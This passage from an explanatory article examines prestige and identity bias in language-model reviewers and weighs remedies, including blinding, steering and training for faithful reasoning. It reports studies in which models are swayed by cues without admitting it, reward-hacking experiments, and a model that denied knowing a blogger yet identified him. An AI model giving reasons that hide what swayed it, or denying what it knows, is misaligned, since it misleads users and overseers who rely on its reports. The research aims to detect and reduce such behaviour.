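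A model could use a similar shortcut for prestige. If famous names sway it more often than obscure ones, it could answer "yes" whenever the author is famous and be right more often than chance. Another model could do the same. To rule this out, an experimenter should compare how often the model answers "yes" for swayed and unswayed verdicts *under the same name*, and have a second model answer from the same conversation.

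Training may produce better answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to explain Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the models had to describe patterns in its activations. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 when explaining itself, while Qwen3 8B scored 70 and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.

But two close relatives of the target model, Llama 3 8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, both scored 77. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar internal representations, not from being the same model. The 70B model's score rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a component to translate the smaller model's activations into a form closer to the 70B model's own.

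Another task used by Li and colleagues is almost the same as the question about prestige. They removed part of a prompt, such as a hint, and recorded whether the answer changed. They then trained models to predict the result from the original prompt, and report that models had an advantage in explaining themselves on this task too.

Replacing the hint with an author's name would directly test whether training can make self-reports of prestige bias accurate. The researchers would remove the names from thousands of reviewed papers, record which verdicts changed, and train the model on some of those results. They would then test it on new papers by authors who weren't in the training examples. Comparing it with a second model trained on the same results would show how much of any improvement came from privileged access.

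A user only needs the model's answers to be correct, whether or not the model has privileged access. But for a single review, removing the name and running the model again several times is simpler than asking the model what it would have done without it.

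## What reduces the bias, and what only hides it?

Hiding the author's name is the most reliable way to keep it from changing a model's verdict, although the model may still recognize the author from the text. Telling the model to ignore the name is less reliable. Training a model to disclose what influenced it can make its stated reasons more accurate without making its verdicts fairer. Tests of a remedy should therefore check whether changing the name still changes the verdict and, if it does, whether the stated reasons mention the name.

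### Removing the label

Removing a name, affiliation or venue from the prompt works for any model, since a model can't be influenced by a label it never sees. It also makes the stated reasons more accurate, because a review that doesn't mention the name no longer leaves out an influence.

But the rest of a manuscript can reveal who wrote it. Acknowledgements and grant numbers can identify a laboratory, and so can a phrase such as "our earlier work" followed by a citation. An editor can delete or reword these, but the topic and style are much harder to disguise.

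Sometimes a paper's title and authors are already in a model's training data. That is how GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six of the ten papers in the audit by Howell and colleagues. The published versions were newer than the training data, but their titles and authors had already appeared in preprints, working papers or news coverage. The researchers altered titles and abstracts to prevent the model from recognizing the papers, but a journal can't easily do the same because it needs an assessment of the abstract as submitted.

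A model can also infer the author of a paper it hasn't seen. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, collected papers from 2024 and 2025 and removed those with earlier preprints. They gave two models each paper's title and abstract with a list of five possible authors. One was the paper's last author, and the others worked on similar topics. Qwen2.5-72B picked the right person 42% of the time and Llama 3 70B 40%, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the other four candidates came from any field, Qwen's accuracy rose to 69%, so a paper's topic alone reveals a good deal about who wrote it.

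The models identified a paper's least published author about as well as its most published one.

Twenty graduate researchers took the same test and were right only 11% of the time. Gloire and Mitra conclude that models are nearly four times as accurate as people, but random guessing would have been right about 20% of the time. The graduate researchers also failed to place the true author in their top four 39% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Something other than ignorance, perhaps the way the study scored ties, must have lowered their results, so comparing the models with chance is more informative than comparing them with these people.

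A model reviewing a paper doesn't receive a shortlist of authors, and when Gloire and Mitra let models name authors freely, the answers were too inconsistent to analyse.

Some newer models may be able to identify writers without a shortlist, at least those with a distinctive style. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, says Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of unpublished text, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes Megan McArdle, another journalist, whose unpublished fiction the same model recognized from passages of 1,441 and 1,132 words. These are anecdotes about people who have published a lot online. In a discussion titled *Claude doesn't know who you are*, one reader reports worse recognition than with Opus 4.7 on a small set of samples. A scientific paper with several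 authors and a conventional style probably contains fewer clues to who wrote it.

Asking a model whether it knows an author is a poor way to check that blinding has worked. The blog post *Claude knows who you are* (2026) reports that Claude denied knowing who the blogger was but reliably identified him from his writing.

Rewriting a text can remove some clues to who wrote it. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had a language model work out who wrote a news article, then used its reasoning to guide a rewrite. The rewritten articles were harder to attribute and kept their meaning. But rewriting a paper can't hide its topic, and it may change how clear the paper seems, which a reviewer is supposed to judge.

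None of these experiments measured whether recognizing an author changes a model's verdict. A model might be able to name the author when asked but not use that knowledge when scoring. To find out, researchers could have the model score blinded papers twice, once in their original wording and once reworded so that it can't identify the author. If recognition matters, rewording should lower the scores of famous authors' papers more than the scores of unknown authors' papers.

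### What does blinding cost?

Hiding names also discards any information they carry about quality. The loss was small in the earlier example, where the two universities' papers differed by one point on average. If they differed by three points, seeing the name would reduce the poor reader's typical error by about 33% and the accurate reader's by 7%. Blinding therefore reduces accuracy more when sources differ greatly and the text is hard to check. Health claims may be such a case, since readers often can't verify them and a medical authority is much more reliable than an anonymous website. Blinding may lose little information for research papers, since the human reviewers who saw names predicted publication no better than those who didn't.

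An organization can consider an author's record without letting the model decide how to use it. The model scores the text with no names attached, and the organization then adjusts the score for the author's record, using a weight it has chosen and published. Readers can then see how much the record counted and avoid counting it again.

Job applications are harder to blind, because the university is part of the applicant's qualifications.

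### Telling the model to ignore the label

In the paper-recommendation task, an instruction to ignore prestige reduced mentions of prestige more than it reduced flips. Research on hiring shows that an instruction can also work in a simple test but fail in realistic use.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested for race and gender bias, not prestige bias. They put different names on real résumés and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With a short, generic prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

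The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points, despite the same warnings. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. The largest gaps in the study were about 12 points, and they consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

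These prompts all contained a warning, so the results don't show how much bias there would have been without one. The warnings may have contributed to the bias by making the models overcorrect. Karvonen and Marks checked whether diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it.

Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in any of the models' explanations. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés where changing the name had changed the decision, and found no mention of race or gender there either.

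Instructions to ignore prestige could fail just as easily when the prompt gains more detail. An editor who tests "ignore the author's affiliation" on a short prompt should test it again with the journal's full guidelines and acceptance rate included.

### Editing the activations

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' activations. They computed a direction for race by taking the difference between a model's average activations on texts about Black and White people, and did the same for gender. While the model read a résumé, they moved each activation to a neutral point along these directions:

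edited activation = *v* − (*p* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction (with length 1), *p* is how far *v* lies along *u*, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If *p* is 3 for one applicant and 1 for another, and *b* is 2, both end up at 2. The model's later calculations then cannot use that direction to tell the applicants apart.

This edit reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them. The researchers had derived the directions from short synthetic scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés, even when names were absent and only a college affiliation suggested the applicant's race. Most models lost little general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three models and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

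If the edit removes an influence, an explanation that doesn't mention that influence also becomes accurate. But the edit requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks tested it only on four open models, and users of a commercial model can't apply it themselves.

Steering might also work less well for prestige than for an expert's endorsement, where it has already shown some promise on exam questions. A model may represent an author's standing in much the same way as the quality of the writing, so removing the first could make it worse at judging the second. Researchers should compute the steering direction from identical papers with different author lines, then check that the edited model can still tell good papers from bad ones.

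### Training models to disclose

Another approach accepts that cues will sway models and tries to make them admit it. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried this with verbalization fine-tuning in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B exam questions with and without a cue pointing to a wrong answer. When the cue changed the answer but Llama didn't admit this in its reasoning, they had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the reasoning to attribute the answer to the cue. When the answer didn't change, they used the reasoning from the version without the cue. They then trained Llama to imitate these examples.

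They compared this method with consistency training, which always uses the reasoning from the version without the cue and so teaches the model to ignore cues. Both methods used only two cues in training, one of which was a black square beside an answer. The table shows the results for five other cues, including a Stanford professor's opinion.

| Training | Answers the cue changed | Admitted when changed | Changed without admission, as a share of all answers |
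|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | slightly over 10% | 43% | 6% |
| Consistency training | 2.5% | 4% | 2.5% |

Verbalization fine-tuning made the model more open about what influenced its verdicts, but did not reduce the influence of prestige. Consistency training made the verdicts much more stable and left fewer hidden influences overall, although the model rarely admitted the influence that remained.

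Turpin and colleagues were instead concerned that later training might reward a model for following cues. They simulated this with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answers the cues suggested. All three versions learned to follow the cues almost every time, but the version with verbalization fine-tuning admitted it in 94% of cases, compared with 11% for the untreated model and 1% after consistency training. The better method therefore depends on whether later training brings the bias back.

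The 94% figure is weak evidence that the model can tell when a cue has swayed it. By then the cues swayed nearly every answer, so a model that always confessed would almost always be right. The results from before reinforcement learning are more useful. The model then avoided false confessions in 97% of the cases where the cue hadn't changed its answer. Suppose a cue changes 10% of answers, and the model admits 43% of those changes and wrongly confesses in 3% of the other cases. Out of 1,000 answers, it would make 43 true confessions and 27 false ones, so about 61% of its confessions would be right. That is far better than the nearly worthless admissions in the earlier example, but the model would still fail to admit the cue's influence on 57 answers.

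### Rewarding reasons that predict the answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model's reasoning if it helps someone else predict what the model would have answered without the cue. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question with a cue and again without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the version with the cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer. It predicts the answer without the cue.
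3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning becomes an example to imitate. If it is wrong, the reasoning becomes an example to avoid, and an untrained copy of the first model rewrites it until the simulator predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed.
4. The researchers train the model on these examples and repeat the process for several rounds.

Wrongly attributing an answer to the cue also misleads the simulator, so the model can't do well by citing the cue every time. On a set of logic problems, the share of influenced answers that the simulator could identify from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

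Hase and Potts also tested six cues that they hadn't used in training. They scored the results with the square root of *r* × *s*, where *r* is the share of influenced answers detected and *s* is the share of uninfluenced answers correctly identified. A model that always or never confesses scores close to zero. For Qwen3-235B, the score on the new cues rose from 35% to 70%. In a direct comparison on GPT-OSS-120B, their method improved the score by 27 points, compared with 5 for verbalization fine-tuning.

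On familiar cues, describing the test in the prompt and asking for faithful reasoning also helped Qwen by about 11 points, but training helped it by about 36.

The method doesn't discourage a model from following cues. In one example, a prompt gave Qwen a legal question and said that Robert Sapolsky, a Stanford professor known for his work on biology and behaviour, favoured answer B. Before training, Qwen chose B and gave a legal argument for it. After training, it argued for A, but then said it would defer to Sapolsky and still chose B.

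Hase and Potts partly chose this outcome. They gave extra weight to examples in which the reasoning corrected a wrong prediction. These were mostly cases where the cue had worked, so too much weight would also have taught the model to follow cues more often. They chose a weight that kept the cues' influence roughly constant in large models. They note that a lower weight can both reduce the influence and improve the simulator's accuracy, so a model can become more candid without becoming less fair.

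The training also failed for cues *against* an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The score for these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. This could matter for prestige, because an obscure affiliation may count against a paper. But the result may not apply to affiliations, because the cues against an answer used explicit negation, which language models often handle badly, and an affiliation contains none.

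No published study has tested either disclosure method on author names in peer review. Hase and Potts used questions with two possible answers, where a changed answer is easy to recognize. If an author's name moved a score from 81 to 82, the change would be harder to detect and explain. The simulator also checks only whether the reasoning predicts the answer the model would give without the cue. The model may have learned that it is useful to write "I would say A, but I defer to the professor", even if no such deliberation produced the answer.

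### A test for users

A user can run a small swap test without any access to the model's training or activations:

1. Prepare three versions of the prompt that differ only in the author line: one with no name, one with a famous name and one with an unknown name. Remove other clues to the real author.
2. Ask for a score out of 100, which reveals small shifts better than a verdict of accept or reject.
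3. Run each version 20 times in new conversations, with memory and personalization turned off.
4. Average the scores for each version, and note how much they vary between identical runs (the repeat-run baseline).
5. Compare the famous name with the unknown one, then each of them with no name. Repeat with other names, because a single pair may differ in more than fame.

Suppose the average scores are 82.5 with the famous name, 81.0 with no name and 80.5 with the unknown name, and scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference between two averages is 2 × √(2/20), or about 0.63. Chance would produce a difference of more than 1.3 points only about one time in 20, so the two-point gap between the names is good evidence that the name shifts the score. The famous name seems to have raised the score compared with no name, but the half-point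 drop for the unknown name could easily be chance.

Twenty runs are too few to detect a small bias. An 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 points, similar to the one in the peer-review audit, would take about 100 runs of each version. With accept-or-reject verdicts, the same chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 runs of each version. A test of a model in general would spread the runs over many texts and use the paired test described earlier.

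A user learns more from this test than from asking the model, because the test measures the name's effect directly. But it can't show whether the shift is a mistake, since the model may be using reputation as evidence. It will also underestimate the effect of standing if the model recognizes the real author in all three versions.

It also can't show whether the name decided a particular verdict, just as a single run couldn't show whether the date label had decided the choice of story in the earlier example. Even the share of verdicts due to a label is uncertain. If a famous name raises a paper's acceptance rate from 50% to 70% and never causes a rejection, it is responsible for 20 of every 70 acceptances (29%). If it does cause some rejections, it must also cause more acceptances to produce the same totals. It could be responsible for at most 50 of the 70 (71%), because the model rejects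 the paper in only half of the runs without the name. More runs would make the two acceptance rates more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. A user who only needs a verdict unaffected by the name can use the average score from the runs without a name.
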